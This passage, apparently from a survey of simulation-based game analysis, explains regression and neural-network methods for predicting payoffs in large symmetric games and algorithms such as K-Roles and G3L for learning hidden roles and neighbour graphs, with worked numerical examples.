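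The check takes little work compared with solving the full game because it tests one mixture at a time. The number of queries it needs depends on the number of strategies and the noise, and hardly at all on the number of profiles in the full game. The check would expose the false equilibrium in the network example, where an agent who stopped creating links would immediately gain 3.

The regret check cannot find equilibria that the reduced game has lost. In the game with odd and even counts, everyone playing A passes with zero regret, but the result does not reveal that another equilibrium exists at one half. Brinkman therefore claims that the equilibria in the thesis have low regret, but does not claim to have found them all.

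## Learning payoffs from a small sample of profiles

Regression can use payoffs from any profiles, including those that player reduction discards. The analyst fits a function to the payoffs from a varied sample of profiles and uses it to predict the payoffs of the others. According to Wellman and colleagues, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and co-workers first did this with simulation data in 2007.

Suppose the analyst wants to add a bidding fraction of 0.4 to the three-bidder auction game without running more auctions. Against two opponents at 0.3, a bidder earns 51.5 at 0.3 and 44.2 at 0.5, so a reasonable guess for 0.4 is the average, 47.85. The simulated value is 50.48. With this guess, 0.4 correctly comes out worse than 0.3, but the estimated loss is 3.7 instead of 1.0.

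Interpolation of this kind needs strategies that lie on a scale, but two trading programs written by different teams, for example, have no midpoint. In *A Regression Approach for Modeling Games with Many Symmetric Players*, Wiedenbeck, Yang and Wellman (2018) therefore generalise over the number of players choosing each strategy and treat the strategies as unrelated categories. They argue that in a game with 100 players, a strategy's payoff should hardly depend on whether 36 or 37 opponents choose some other strategy.

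Symmetry makes this regression feasible. If 100 players with five strategies each were all different, the input would need 500 yes-or-no entries to record every player's choice, and the analyst would have to fit a separate function for each player. In a symmetric game, the input is just the number of players choosing each strategy, which is five counts however many players there are, and the analyst fits only five functions, one per strategy.

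### Gaussian processes on counts

Wiedenbeck and Wellman first tried this in 2015, using Gaussian process regression, and the 2018 paper develops the same approach. The method predicts the payoff of a new profile from the payoffs of similar ones. Let $x$ be the new profile's list of counts, and let $y$ list the observed payoffs to strategy $a$ in profiles $x_1, x_2, \dots$ The prediction is

$$\hat v_a(x) = k(x)^{\top} K^{-1} y, \qquad k(x, x') = c \, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

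The function on the right measures the similarity of two profiles. This similarity decreases with the distance between them, at a rate set by the length scale $\ell$. The vector $k(x)$ holds the new profile's similarity to each observed profile. The matrix $K$ holds the similarities among the observed profiles, and its inverse keeps a cluster of nearly identical profiles from counting several times.

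Suppose a game has 100 players and two strategies, and the analyst has seen only one profile, with 36 players on the first strategy and a payoff of 10. If $\ell = 10$, the predicted payoff with 37 players on that strategy is $10 \times e^{-0.01} = 9.9$, which is sensible. With 50 players it is $10 \times e^{-1.96} = 1.4$. The prediction falls because this method predicts a payoff near zero when there are no data nearby.

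Each strategy gets its own regression, fitted to the profiles where at least one player uses it. Wiedenbeck and Wellman got better equilibria in 2015 by predicting the difference between a strategy's payoff and the profile's average payoff. Replicator dynamics depends on payoff differences between strategies, and this adjustment removes broad trends that affect all strategies alike. In the 2018 paper, Wiedenbeck and colleagues restrict the length scale to between 1 and the number of players, and warn that a fitted value close to either limit sometimes indicates a poor fit.

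Wiedenbeck and colleagues' first attempts predicted payoffs well on average but produced surprisingly bad equilibria. The errors were concentrated at the edges of the profile space, where zero or one player uses some strategy. Random samples contain few such profiles, but these profiles matter greatly for finding equilibria, which usually involve only a few strategies. For example, suppose 100 players mix over two out of five strategies. The regret of that mixture depends on 101 profiles that use only those two strategies and 300 in which one player has switched to an unused strategy. The whole game has 4,598,126 profiles, so an evenly spread sample of 5,000 would on average contain less than half of one relevant profile. They fixed this by adding many more edge profiles to the data.

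### From predicted payoffs to deviation payoffs

A fitted function can predict the payoff of any profile, but a deviation payoff is still a sum over all opponent configurations. With 100 players and five strategies there are about 4.4 million of them. The 2018 paper compares four ways to avoid the full sum:

- **Sampling** draws random profiles from the mixture and averages their predicted payoffs. It is unbiased, but the estimate changes from one draw to the next, which upsets most equilibrium solvers.
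- **Point estimation** makes one prediction, at the average counts. It is fast and smooth, and its bias disappears as the number of players grows.
- **Neighbour estimation** takes a weighted average over the most likely profile and those a few switches away. The estimate jumps whenever the most likely profile changes, and the jumps sometimes stopped the solver from converging.
- **Integration** replaces the multinomial distribution of opponents with a bell curve, which turns the sum into an integral with an exact formula.

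With two strategies, the formula is short enough to write out. Let $x$ be the number of opponents on the first strategy, and write the similarity to observed profile $i$ as $c\,e^{-(x-x_i)^2/2\lambda^2}$. If each of the $N-1$ opponents plays the first strategy with probability $p$, their number has mean $\mu = (N-1)p$ and variance $V = (N-1)p(1-p)$. The average similarity is then approximately

$$\tilde k_i = c\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda^2 + V}}\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu - x_i)^2}{2(\lambda^2 + V)}\right)$$

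This is the original similarity curve, made lower and wider to reflect the randomness of the opponents. Putting these values in place of $k(x)$ in the prediction formula gives the deviation payoff directly. (The paper's general formula leaves out the factor of −1/2 in the exponent and the number of players in the variance, so anyone programming it should rederive it.)

The square-of-the-share example from the discussion of player reduction shows how large the errors are. There are 25 agents, each of whom plays the first strategy with probability 1/2, and the payoff is the square of the share of opponents on that strategy. Assume the regression has learned the payoff function perfectly, so that the only errors come from averaging:

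| Method | Deviation payoff |
|---|---|
| Exact sum | 0.260 |
| Sampling, 100 profiles | 0.260 on average, typically off by 0.010 |
| Point estimation | 0.250 |
| Neighbour estimation, up to two switches | 0.253 |
| Integration | 0.260 |
| Deviation-preserving reduction, five players | 0.313 |

Wiedenbeck and colleagues saw the same pattern when they gave the regression all 101 profiles of a game with 100 players and two strategies. Integration matched the true curve almost exactly. However, they derived integration only for fully symmetric games and this measure of similarity, while the other three methods work with any regression and any number of roles.

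### Regression against player reduction

Both papers compare regression with deviation-preserving reduction on randomly generated action-graph games, whose compact form makes it possible to calculate true payoffs. The 2015 games had 17 to 81 players and six to eight strategies, and the largest had more than six billion profiles. The reduction used ten samples of each profile it required, and the regression used the same total number of samples, spread over more profiles. Wiedenbeck and Wellman first estimated the average payoff players receive under various mixtures. The regression did about as well as a five-player reduction in the 17-player games and substantially better in all the larger ones.

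Wiedenbeck and Wellman then looked for equilibria in games with 61 players, varying the amount of data. With 360 samples, enough for a two-player reduction, the regression had far higher regret than the reduction. They blame the zero default, because 360 samples left large regions of the game with no data nearby. With every larger data set, the regression had significantly lower regret than the reduction.

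The 2018 tests covered 120 games with 33, 65 or 129 players. These sizes favour the reduction because each player then has 32, 64 or 128 opponents, who divide evenly among the reduced players. The data were also the profiles that the reduction needs. Regression still predicted deviation payoffs more accurately at every size and in nearly every kind of game, and integration was clearly the best variant. Neighbour estimation did not consistently beat point estimation, although it makes many more predictions.

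When payoffs are noisy, an analyst using a reduction can simulate each profile many times or simulate more profiles for a larger reduced game. In 15 games with noisy payoffs, repeating each profile up to 20 times improved the reduction's results for a given number of simulations, but 100 repetitions were too many. Regression with integration had lower error and lower regret than any of these versions of the reduction. It averages out noise across neighbouring profiles, so it relies less on repeating each one.

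These results are good evidence that regression makes better use of data when payoffs are smooth. However, every test game used a formula to generate payoffs rather than a market or network simulator. A payoff that drops suddenly, as in the bar that holds four people, would be hard to capture with a similarity curve that spreads each observation over its neighbours.

Gaussian processes also need more memory and computation as data accumulate. The matrix $K$ has a row and a column for every observation, so 5,000 observations require 25 million entries, and integration compares each new mixture with all 5,000 profiles. In later tests in *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games* (Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck, 2019), the method could handle at most five strategies and 5,000 queries.

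### Learning deviation payoffs directly

Sokota and colleagues skip the payoffs of pure profiles and train a neural network to predict deviation payoffs from the mixture itself. A neural network is a flexible function with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes to fit the data. For a symmetric game, the procedure is:

1. Choose a symmetric mixed profile at random, say with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.
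2. Draw a strategy for each player from those probabilities.
3. Run the simulator once on the resulting pure profile, and record the payoff to each strategy that somebody used, together with the original mixture.
4. After many repetitions, train the network to predict the recorded payoffs from the mixtures. It has one output per strategy.
5. Find equilibria with a solver that uses the network's predictions.
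6. Choose new mixtures close to each candidate equilibrium, query the simulator as before, retrain the network on all the data, and solve again.

A single query gives a very noisy estimate of a deviation payoff. But training minimises the squared error of the network's predictions, and the best prediction is then the average outcome, which is the deviation payoff. The network can therefore learn from one query per mixture, provided it sees enough similar mixtures.

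The deviation payoff is also smoother than the payoffs it averages. In the ten-person bar that holds four, the payoff from visiting falls from 4 to −6 when the number of other visitors goes from three to four. But if each of the others visits with probability $p$, the expected payoff declines gradually, from 3.1 at $p = 0.2$ to 0.1 at $p = 0.35$ and −3.5 at $p = 0.5$. A network can learn that curve easily. With 10,000 people and a bar of proportional size, attendance hardly varies for a given $p$, so nearly the whole drop occurs as $p$ rises by about two percentage points. Large populations therefore make this approach easier only if the payoffs themselves are smooth.

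The last step directs queries to where accuracy matters. Whether a mixture is an equilibrium depends only on the deviation payoffs at that mixture, so errors elsewhere matter only if they misdirect the search. Sokota and colleagues use half their queries on the initial sample and divide the rest among ten rounds of resampling. With 5,000 queries, that means 2,500 at first and 250 in each round. The new mixtures lie about 0.05 from the candidate equilibrium on average. Some of the random draws have negative probabilities, so the method moves them to the nearest valid mixture, in which at least one strategy has zero probability. This gives the network more examples at the edges of the mixture space, where it would otherwise have few, and it improved the results.

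The published training rule has a small flaw. It counts each strategy once per profile, however many players chose it, and the published formula for count tables has the same misweighting. If 100 players each choose a strategy with probability 0.2, a player using it faces 19.8 others on that strategy on average, but the average in the training data is 19.0. This error hardly matters with 100 players and smooth payoffs, and the correction for the count-table formula also removes it.

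### Tests with up to 10,000 players

Sokota and colleagues also tested their method on generated action-graph games, with payoffs scaled to mean zero and standard deviation one. Some were congestion games. In others, payoffs were the sum or product of a polynomial and a sine wave. With 100 players, five strategies and up to 5,000 queries, their method and the Gaussian process did about equally well on congestion games. On both kinds of sine game, the Gaussian process had much higher regret.

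They then added noise to the additive sine games. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 made almost no difference. With a standard deviation of 0.5, half that of the payoffs, the network still found mixtures about as good as the Gaussian process had found from the same number of noise-free queries. They used a single noisy payoff for each strategy in a profile. A simulator that adds separate noise to each player's payoff would be easier to learn from, because the analyst could average over all players using the same strategy.

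The other tests varied the size of the game. With five strategies, regret in additive sine games fell as the number of players increased. Sokota and colleagues suggest this may be because a profile with more players is less likely to leave a strategy unused, so each query provides data on more strategies. They do not expect the improvement to hold for games in general. With 10,000 players, the method also performed well with many more strategies. In preliminary experiments, its performance deteriorated much faster when there were about as many strategies as players.

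For games with several roles, the input is one mixture per role. Sokota and colleagues divided 1,200 players and 12 strategies equally among varying numbers of roles, and results mostly improved as the number of roles increased. This test understates the difficulty that roles usually add, because dividing the strategies among roles gives each player fewer options and shrinks the game. With one role the game has about $2 \times 10^{26}$ profiles, while six roles with two strategies each would have $6.6 \times 10^{13}$. When an analyst splits traders into roles that all keep the same 12 strategies, the game grows, and six roles would need 72 probabilities as input instead of 12. The test does show that the network can handle several roles, which the integration method cannot.

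Symmetry is essential here too. A network that accepted a different mixture for each of 100 players would have 500 inputs, and a few thousand queries would cover almost none of the possible combinations of mixtures. Sokota and colleagues therefore learn payoffs only for profiles in which all players in a role use the same mixture. As a result, the method misses asymmetric equilibria.

### Checking a candidate

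A candidate mixture can have low regret in a learned model simply because the model's predictions are wrong. The analyst can check for this by sampling, as Brinkman does for reduced games, with every player's strategy drawn from that mixture. If the regret estimated from the samples differs from the model's estimate, the analyst needs more data.

Sokota and colleagues evaluated this check on mixtures they already knew had low regret, in games with 100 players and five strategies. They found that reliable estimates take many queries, so they used 1,000 per mixture. The estimates were quite accurate in congestion games but often too high in the sine games.

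Sampling noise tends to inflate estimated regret, because regret depends on the best deviation and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high by chance. Suppose all five strategies are equally good, so the true regret is zero, and payoffs vary with a standard deviation of 1 from one query to the next. After 1,000 queries, each strategy's average has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{1000} = 0.032$. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five averages exceeds the true value by $1.16 \times 0.032 = 0.037$ on average, so an exact equilibrium appears to have a regret of about 0.037. Halving this bias requires four times as many queries.

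The error leads an analyst to reject good candidates more often than to accept bad ones, which is the safer mistake, but it is still a problem if the analyst wants to certify a regret below 0.01. Strategies with very low probability are another problem because they rarely appear in profiles drawn from the mixture. Brinkman's version avoids this by assigning one agent to each strategy in turn.

### One model for a family of games

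Most simulators have settings that affect the players' incentives, such as the fee in a market or the reserve price in an auction. Analysts usually choose a few values and build a separate game for each. Gatchel and Wiedenbeck (2023), in *Learning Parameterized Families of Games*, train one deviation-payoff network for the whole family of games, with the setting as an extra input. Data from one value then help predict payoffs at nearby values, so the single network is more accurate than separate networks and needs less data.

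The approach relies on symmetry for the same reason as before, and symmetry also means one network can cover markets of many sizes. Wellman and colleagues mention the number of players as a possible setting. If the input listed every player's choice, its length would change with that number. A common mixture over five strategies always has five probabilities, however many players there are.

*Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (Gatchel and Wellman, 2026) extends this to Bayesian games, in which each player has private information, called a type. In its example, five advertisers compete in an auction for four ad slots on a search page. Each advertiser has a private valuation and a quality score. They bid once, see the provisional result, and can then try to change their bids, but a change reaches the auction in time only with some probability. The advertisers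 choose among ten strategies. The seller wants to know which reserve requirement brings in the most revenue.

With five players, a count table for this auction has only 2,002 profiles. But each payoff depends on randomly drawn types, so each profile needs many samples, and the seller wants to compare many reserves. A grid of 300 reserves would need 300 tables, or about 600,000 profiles. The main saving here comes from sharing data across reserves.

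Gatchel and Wellman compare two networks. The first uses the mixture and the reserve to predict a strategy's payoff averaged over all types. The second also takes the player's own valuation and quality score as inputs, and the analyst averages its predictions over thousands of randomly drawn types. To collect training data for a strategy, they assign it to one player and draw only the four opponents' strategies from the mixture. This avoids the earlier training rule's weighting error, which could be serious with five players, and provides data on strategies that the mixture never uses.

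They trained both networks on reserves up to 8 and tested them up to 15. For each candidate equilibrium, they ran extra simulations and rejected it if its estimated regret exceeded 0.01:

| | Average types first | Condition on own type |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates rejected, reserves up to 8 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Candidates rejected, reserves above 8 | 43.7% | 1.9% |
| Reserves above 8 with no confirmed equilibrium, out of 140 | 69 | 2 |

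The two perform equally well within the range of the training data, but only the second remains reliable outside it. This is probably because the reserve excludes any bidder whose valuation multiplied by quality score falls below it, and a network that receives both numbers can learn this rule and apply it at higher reserves. The advantage disappeared when Gatchel and Wellman limited the training range to reserves of at most 4 or 5, which also left the networks with less data.

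Revenue is highest on a plateau between reserves of about 6 and 8. The first network leaves so many gaps above 8 that a seller choosing a reserve could not rule out a second peak near 11. The second network shows that there isn't one. The difference between the networks comes from using each player's type, not from symmetry, which allows both to have a small input.

Gatchel and Wellman also used the second network to construct a new strategy that divides bidders into five groups by type and picks the best of the ten original strategies for each group. A player who switched to this strategy gained more than 0.01, so the confirmed equilibria no longer hold once it is available.

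### Predicting payoffs without symmetry

Regression can also exploit similarities between strategies, which doesn't require the players to be interchangeable. One approach is matrix completion, which estimates the missing entries in a two-player payoff table. *Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion* uses it to rank strategies with α-Rank, a method based on an evolutionary process. The paper assumes that agents with similar skills get similar payoffs against the same opponents. The table then has low rank, so a short list of numbers for each strategy is enough to reproduce it.

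If the payoff table has rank $r$, each row and each column has a list of $r$ numbers, and each payoff is the sum of the products of matching numbers in its row's and column's lists. With 1,000 strategies and a rank of 5, these lists contain 10,000 numbers, while the table has a million. The paper proves that on the order of $n r \log n$ entries are enough to rank $n$ strategies well, which in this example is about 35,000, up to a constant factor. This saving comes from the low rank and doesn't rely on player symmetry.

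COPSRO, a 2025 method by Zhengdao Shao and colleagues, uses matrix completion and is designed for existing data. The survey by Wellman and colleagues describes it as having a conservative bias that favours equilibria with relatively good support in the data. This caution makes sense when no new queries are possible, because a solver will favour strategies whose payoffs the model overestimates, and nobody can run the simulator to check them. But a pessimistic estimate can hide a profitable deviation, so low regret in the completed table does not guarantee low regret in the true game. As the survey describes it, the method does not require interchangeable players.

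The cybersecurity study by Lanier and colleagues also predicts payoffs without symmetry. An attacker and a defender have different strategies and aims, so a profile cannot be summarized by counting how many players choose each strategy. The predictions use a description of each strategy, such as a summary of how a neural-network controller responds to a fixed set of situations. An ensemble of small networks estimates the payoff for each pair of descriptions, and disagreement between the networks indicates how uncertain the estimate is. The method then chooses which pairs to simulate by multiplying this uncertainty by how often each side's strategy appears in estimated equilibria.

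It can afford to leave many payoffs inaccurate because most of them cannot affect the answer. A player's regret depends only on payoffs against strategies that the opponent actually uses. If the players have $n_D$ and $n_A$ strategies, and $s_D$ and $s_A$ of them are in the equilibrium supports, then the number of pairs that matter is

$$n_D s_A + n_A s_D - s_D s_A$$

If each player has 21 strategies, two of them in the support, this is 80 of the 441 pairs. With twelve in each support, it is 360, so the saving is small.

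Lanier and colleagues measured how much each part of their method contributed on Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide soldiers among battlefields. Each round of the search could simulate only 5 per cent of the payoff table. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, simulating random pairs and using a flat guess for the rest gave a regret of 0.293. Replacing the guess with learned predictions reduced the regret to 0.162, and choosing the pairs by their score reduced it further to 0.082. Choosing them instead by the rule of Sokota and colleagues, which samples mostly near a candidate equilibrium, gave 0.120. In a second game, the difference between the two rules was not statistically significant. Simulating every pair on Blotto gave 0.045 but took about three times as much computation.

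Predicting payoffs from descriptions of strategies is less reliable than predicting them from counts of players. In a symmetric game, the counts fully determine the expected payoffs, but two controllers with identical descriptions can have very different payoffs because they may behave differently in situations the descriptions leave out. Lanier and colleagues prove that any fixed rule relying only on descriptions and past results can forever miss the pair that matters, so their method also simulates some pairs at random.

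## Finding hidden roles and neighbourhoods in payoff data

Simulated payoffs come without a list of which players share a role or a graph of who affects whom. There are more than $10^{142}$ ways to sort 300 players into three roles, so any method for finding the structure has to search selectively.

### Clustering players by average payoff

Ficici and colleagues made the first attempt in 2008, in the paper that introduced the twins reduction. In their main test, vendors of different products choose where to trade. A vendor's payoff is a baseline plus an amount, positive or negative, for every other vendor at the same location. These amounts differ from pair to pair, so no two vendors are exactly alike, but vendors who sell the same kind of product are similar.

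The method averages the payoffs each player received from each strategy across random profiles. With two locations, these averages place each vendor at a point on a plane. The k-means algorithm then groups the points. It picks several initial centres, assigns each player to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its players, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The result depends on the initial centres, so Ficici and colleagues run the algorithm several times and keep the grouping that gives the best linear regression fit to the payoffs.

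Clustering reduces the number of profiles needed. Fifteen random profiles of 100 vendors provide 1,500 payoffs, or about 375 for each combination of cluster and location if there are two of each. With these data, the method reached the regret of 3.06 reported earlier, compared with 64.44 when each vendor chose the location where its average payoff had been highest. In a separate set of trials, the method reached a regret of 1.31 with only five profiles.

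However, players with the same average payoffs can belong in different roles. Suppose 50 antique dealers and 50 bars each choose one of two streets. A business gains 1 for every other business of its own kind in the same street and loses 2 for every business of the other kind there. If everyone chooses at random, a business expects to share its street with 24.5 others of its own kind and 25 of the other kind, for an expected payoff of $24.5 - 50 = -25.5$. All 100 businesses have the same average payoffs, so k-means can only split them by noise. An analyst who treats them as one role will find the equilibrium in which everyone chooses at random but miss the one with dealers in one street and bars in the other, where everyone earns 49.

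Ficici and colleagues accepted this risk deliberately, because recording how each player's payoff varies with what the others do would have added dimensions, making clustering slower and increasing the data it needed.

### Learning a graph from prediction errors

In *Learning Graphical Game Models* (2009), Duong, Vorobeychik and colleagues look for neighbours instead of roles. To test a proposed neighbourhood for a player, they group the data so that the player and all the proposed neighbours make the same choices within each group. They use each group's average payoff as its prediction, and measure how well the neighbourhood fits by the squared prediction errors.

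Duong and colleagues prove that adding another neighbour never worsens the fit to the same data, because it splits each group into smaller ones with their own averages. An unrestricted search could therefore link every player to every other without worsening the fit, so the researchers limit the number of neighbours per player.

Their greedy algorithm starts with no neighbours and repeatedly adds the player who reduces the error most, until it reaches the limit. They compare it with branch-and-bound search, which discards a whole family of neighbourhoods once it can show that none will beat the best one found so far. Branch and bound always finds the neighbourhood with the smallest error on the data.

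The tests used randomly generated games with 10 or 13 players and two strategies each. When the data covered every profile, greedy search was nearly as accurate as branch and bound and much faster, even with heavy noise. When the data covered only 50 profiles, branch and bound was considerably more accurate and no longer much slower. Greedy search never removes a neighbour, so one added by mistake because data was scarce keeps taking up one of the available places.

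Branch and bound would be too slow with 100 players, even though data is always scarce in large games, which seems to favour it. Pruning more than halved the running time in the small games, but the number of possible neighbourhoods is so much larger here that a saving of that size would not be enough.

### The price of certainty

In *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* (2013), Fearnley, Gairing and colleagues study how many queries an analyst needs to be sure of finding an equilibrium when the simulator has no noise. Without structure to exploit, an algorithm may have to query all $m^2$ profiles to find an exact equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game with $m$ strategies per player.

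One method for graphical games needs only polynomially many queries, even if the graph is unknown. If at most $d$ other players affect any one player's payoff, the method fixes a default strategy and queries every profile in which at most $d+1$ players depart from it. If two of these profiles differ only in player $j$'s strategy, and player $i$'s payoff changes, then $j$ is a neighbour of $i$.

No link can escape this test. If $j$ ever affects $i$, some pair of profiles in the full game shows it. Resetting everyone outside $i$'s neighbourhood to the default leaves $i$'s payoffs in both profiles unchanged. At most $d+1$ players, $i$ and the neighbours, are then away from the default, so the method has already queried both profiles. The number of queries is

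$$\sum_{j=0}^{d+1} \binom{n}{j} (m-1)^j$$

With a fixed $d$, this grows polynomially with the number of players, but it is still about 1.27 billion queries for the game with 100 players, two strategies and five neighbours each. If the analyst already knows the graph, about 560 random queries fill nearly all of that game's payoff tables, so finding the graph with certainty takes over two million times as many queries as filling the tables. Fearnley and colleagues expect their algorithm to be less efficient in practice than the methods of Duong and colleagues, which are not guaranteed to find every link.

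Finding hidden groups is much easier for someone who can set the payoffs than for an analyst studying a simulated market, who has to work with whatever payoffs the market produces. In *Deviate or Not*, Xu, Feng and Fang (2024) look for coalitions, groups of players who secretly pool their winnings. In each round they design a game, propose a strategy for every player and observe who would depart from it. In their basic test, one player can give up 1 so that another gains 2, which is worthwhile only if the two pool their winnings. They combine many such offers in one game and halve every player's list of possible partners at once, so they find all the coalitions in about $\log_2 n + 2$ rounds, or nine for 100 players.

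### K-Roles

Li and Wellman alternate between learning the structure and solving the game. Their K-Roles algorithm assumes that the players fall roughly into a number of roles, which the analyst chooses in advance:

1. Start with any guess at the solution, and query the simulator at profiles drawn near it.
2. Estimate each player's deviation payoffs by averaging the new payoffs from each strategy. If a player never used a strategy, substitute that player's average over all strategies.
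3. Cluster the players into roles according to these estimates.
4. Fit one payoff function per role to the stored data. Its inputs are the numbers of players in each role who chose each strategy.
5. Solve for an equilibrium in which everyone in a role uses the same mixture, then return to step 1 with this as the new guess.

Resampling near the current solution can separate players who looked identical at first. Suppose an arbitrary first clustering of the 100 businesses puts 30 dealers and 20 bars in role A, and the rest in role B. If each role takes its own street, the average member of role A earns −23 and would earn −28 by moving, so the model has an equilibrium with the roles on different streets. Near that profile, dealers in both roles earn about 30 more in the first street than in the second, while bars earn about 30 more in the second. K-means clustering on both payoffs would then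 separate the dealers from the bars. But if the solver returned the mixture in which everyone chooses at random, the next round of data would be as uninformative as the first.

Li and Wellman try another clustering method before k-means. Hierarchical clustering starts with every player in a separate group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. They measure the distance between players $i$ and $j$ at the current solution $\sigma$ by

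$$\left( \sum_a \sum_b \sigma_i(a)\, \sigma_j(b)\, \big| u_i(a, \sigma_{-i}) - u_j(b, \sigma_{-j}) \big|^2 \right)^{1/2}$$

This formula compares every strategy that $i$ uses with every strategy that $j$ uses, even when they differ. When role A is in the first street and role B in the second, a dealer in the first street and a bar in the second both earn −11, so the distance between them is zero and the algorithm would group them. At any exact equilibrium, all the strategies a player uses earn the same, so the distance reduces to the difference between the two players' payoffs. Comparing each strategy only with itself would avoid the problem. The published experiments use k-means only when hierarchical clustering produces a group of fewer than 20 players.

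### The test with three hidden roles

Li and Wellman tested K-Roles on randomly generated games in which 300 players each had three strategies and belonged to one of three roles. Even with the roles known, the count table for a game with 100 players per role would contain about 137 billion profiles. K-Roles made 100 queries in each round and stored up to 1,000 results to train its payoff functions. The simulator added noise with a standard deviation of 0.22.

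The experiments compared K-Roles with the method of Ficici and colleagues, which was given either 100 or 1,000 queries. Averaged over 30 runs, K-Roles found solutions with lower regret within a few rounds, so it needed only a few hundred queries to outperform the other method with 1,000. The improvement came partly from better clusters and partly from the growing amount of data.

Li and Wellman scored the clusters with the Rand statistic, the share of player pairs that two groupings both put together or both keep apart. Random groups of equal size would score 5/9, or 0.56, against the true roles. K-Roles started from a random assignment and quickly recovered the true roles.

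The test conditions were favourable because the games had exactly three roles and the algorithm was set to find three. In a market, the number of roles is not known, and the test does not show what happens when the analyst asks for too few or too many. The test is good evidence that clustering works when clear groups exist, but it gives little guidance on how to tell whether they do.

### G3L and the limit on neighbours

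The second algorithm, Greedy Graphical Game Learning (G3L), runs the same loop with neighbourhoods in place of roles. Each player's neighbourhood starts with only that player. At every step, the algorithm evaluates adding or dropping any one neighbour and makes the change that reduces the prediction error most. It stops when no permitted change reduces the error, then solves the resulting graphical game with a version of the Govindan-Wilson algorithm.

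Removing a neighbour never reduces the error on the same data, so in practice the search only adds neighbours, as the greedy algorithm of Duong and colleagues does. With noisy payoffs, almost any extra player seems to improve the fit slightly, so the search continues to the size limit even if a player has only one real neighbour.

The limit, which counts the player itself, has to be high enough to include the real neighbours but low enough for the data to fill the payoff tables. The figures below assume 1,000 uniformly random queries and the same noise as in the tests.

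| Strategies | Size limit | Entries per player | Samples per entry | Typical error from noise | Terms in a deviation payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 125 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 64 | 16 | 0.06 | 32 |
| 2 | 9 | 512 | 2 | 0.16 | 256 |
| 3 | 4 | 81 | 12 | 0.06 | 27 |
| 3 | 6 | 729 | 1.4 | 0.19 | 243 |

The quantity in the last column affects solving time. Li and Wellman limited neighbourhood size to six with two strategies and four with three, and these limits are about equally demanding on all these measures. In a separate test of prediction accuracy, they confirmed that a higher limit can give a better model but needs more data to do so.

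### Biased voting

G3L's main test was the voting game mentioned earlier. A player's payoff from voting for a party is their preference score for it multiplied by the share of their neighbours who vote the same way. Players have five neighbours on average.

The benchmark was iterated best response, which repeatedly picks a random player and switches that player to the best strategy against the other players' current strategies. Both methods had 1,000 queries, and the results are averages over 20 runs. Total regret is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone.

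| Players | Parties | Regret, G3L | Regret, best response | Total regret, G3L | Total regret, best response | True neighbours found by G3L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.165 | 0.315 | 0.337 | 0.797 | 90.7% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.298 | 0.513 | 1.447 | 1.601 | 69.8% |
| 200 | 2 | 0.075 | 0.661 | 0.207 | 5.178 | 91.5% |

G3L had lower regret in all three games. With three parties, however, total regret was nearly the same for both methods, so G3L's advantage there came mostly from lower regret for its worst-placed player.

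The gap is large with 200 players partly because best response is a weak benchmark. If each best response takes one query per party, 1,000 queries allow 500 switches, an average of only 2.5 per player. Best response also uses only one of the 200 payoffs from each query, while G3L uses all of them. It can only settle on a pure equilibrium, which this game may not have.

The share of neighbours found drops sharply with three parties, mostly because of the size limit. If the number of neighbours varies as it does in a standard random graph with an average of five, even a perfect search would find only about 90 per cent of them with a limit of six, and about 70 per cent with a limit of four. G3L's scores are close to these ceilings. The measure also ignores false neighbours. A search that finds both of a player's real neighbours but adds three false ones counts as a complete success, although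 the three extra players make that player's table eight times as large.

In another test with 100 players and two parties, Li and Wellman added 100 queries near the current solution in each round. From the first round on, G3L had lower regret than the benchmark. Over later rounds, its solutions improved and it found more of the true neighbours.

### A pair of neighbours that greedy search misses

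Greedy search suits the voting game because each neighbour's vote has a visible effect on a player's payoff. One more vote for the player's party raises the payoff, whatever the other neighbours do. In some other games, neighbours affect payoffs only in combination.

Suppose player X has a risky strategy that pays 1 if players Y and Z choose differently and 0 if they choose alike, and a safe strategy that always pays 0.6. In the data, Y and Z each choose between two strategies by tossing a fair coin. Consider how well different neighbourhoods predict the risky payoff:

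| Neighbours in the model | Predicted payoff | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Y only | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Z only | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Y and Z | 0 or 1, always correct | 0 |

Knowing only Y's choice doesn't help, because Z is equally likely to match it or not, and the same is true of knowing only Z's choice. Greedy search evaluates one addition at a time, so neither player appears useful, although adding both would eliminate the error.

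The resulting model assigns the risky strategy a value of 0.5, so the safe one appears better. If Y and Z always choose differently in equilibrium, X could gain 0.4 by playing the risky strategy instead. As with the overlooked factory on plot 3, more data would not correct the error.

This case contradicts a claim by Duong and colleagues. They argue that greedy search recovers the graph as well as any method when the data cover every profile without noise, because it adds only true neighbours until none remain. They do prove that a false neighbour cannot reduce the error under these conditions. But a true neighbour may not reduce it either, and then the search has no basis for choosing between them. Their experiments would not have revealed this problem because they used random payoffs, in which exact cancellation almost never occurs.

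Computer scientists had already studied the same problem for functions of yes-or-no inputs. In *When Does Greedy Learning of Relevant Features Succeed?*, Arpe and Reischuk (2006) characterise exactly the functions for which a standard greedy algorithm finds every input that matters. The classic example of its failure is a function that depends only on whether two inputs differ.

Noise gives the search a small chance of finding Y and Z. With 100 players and a few hundred samples, some players will appear to reduce the error slightly by chance, and Y and Z are as likely as any others to be among them. Once the search has added one of the pair, adding the other reduces the error dramatically. If the search can add only five neighbours, one of the pair must be among the first four, which happens about 8 per cent of the time.

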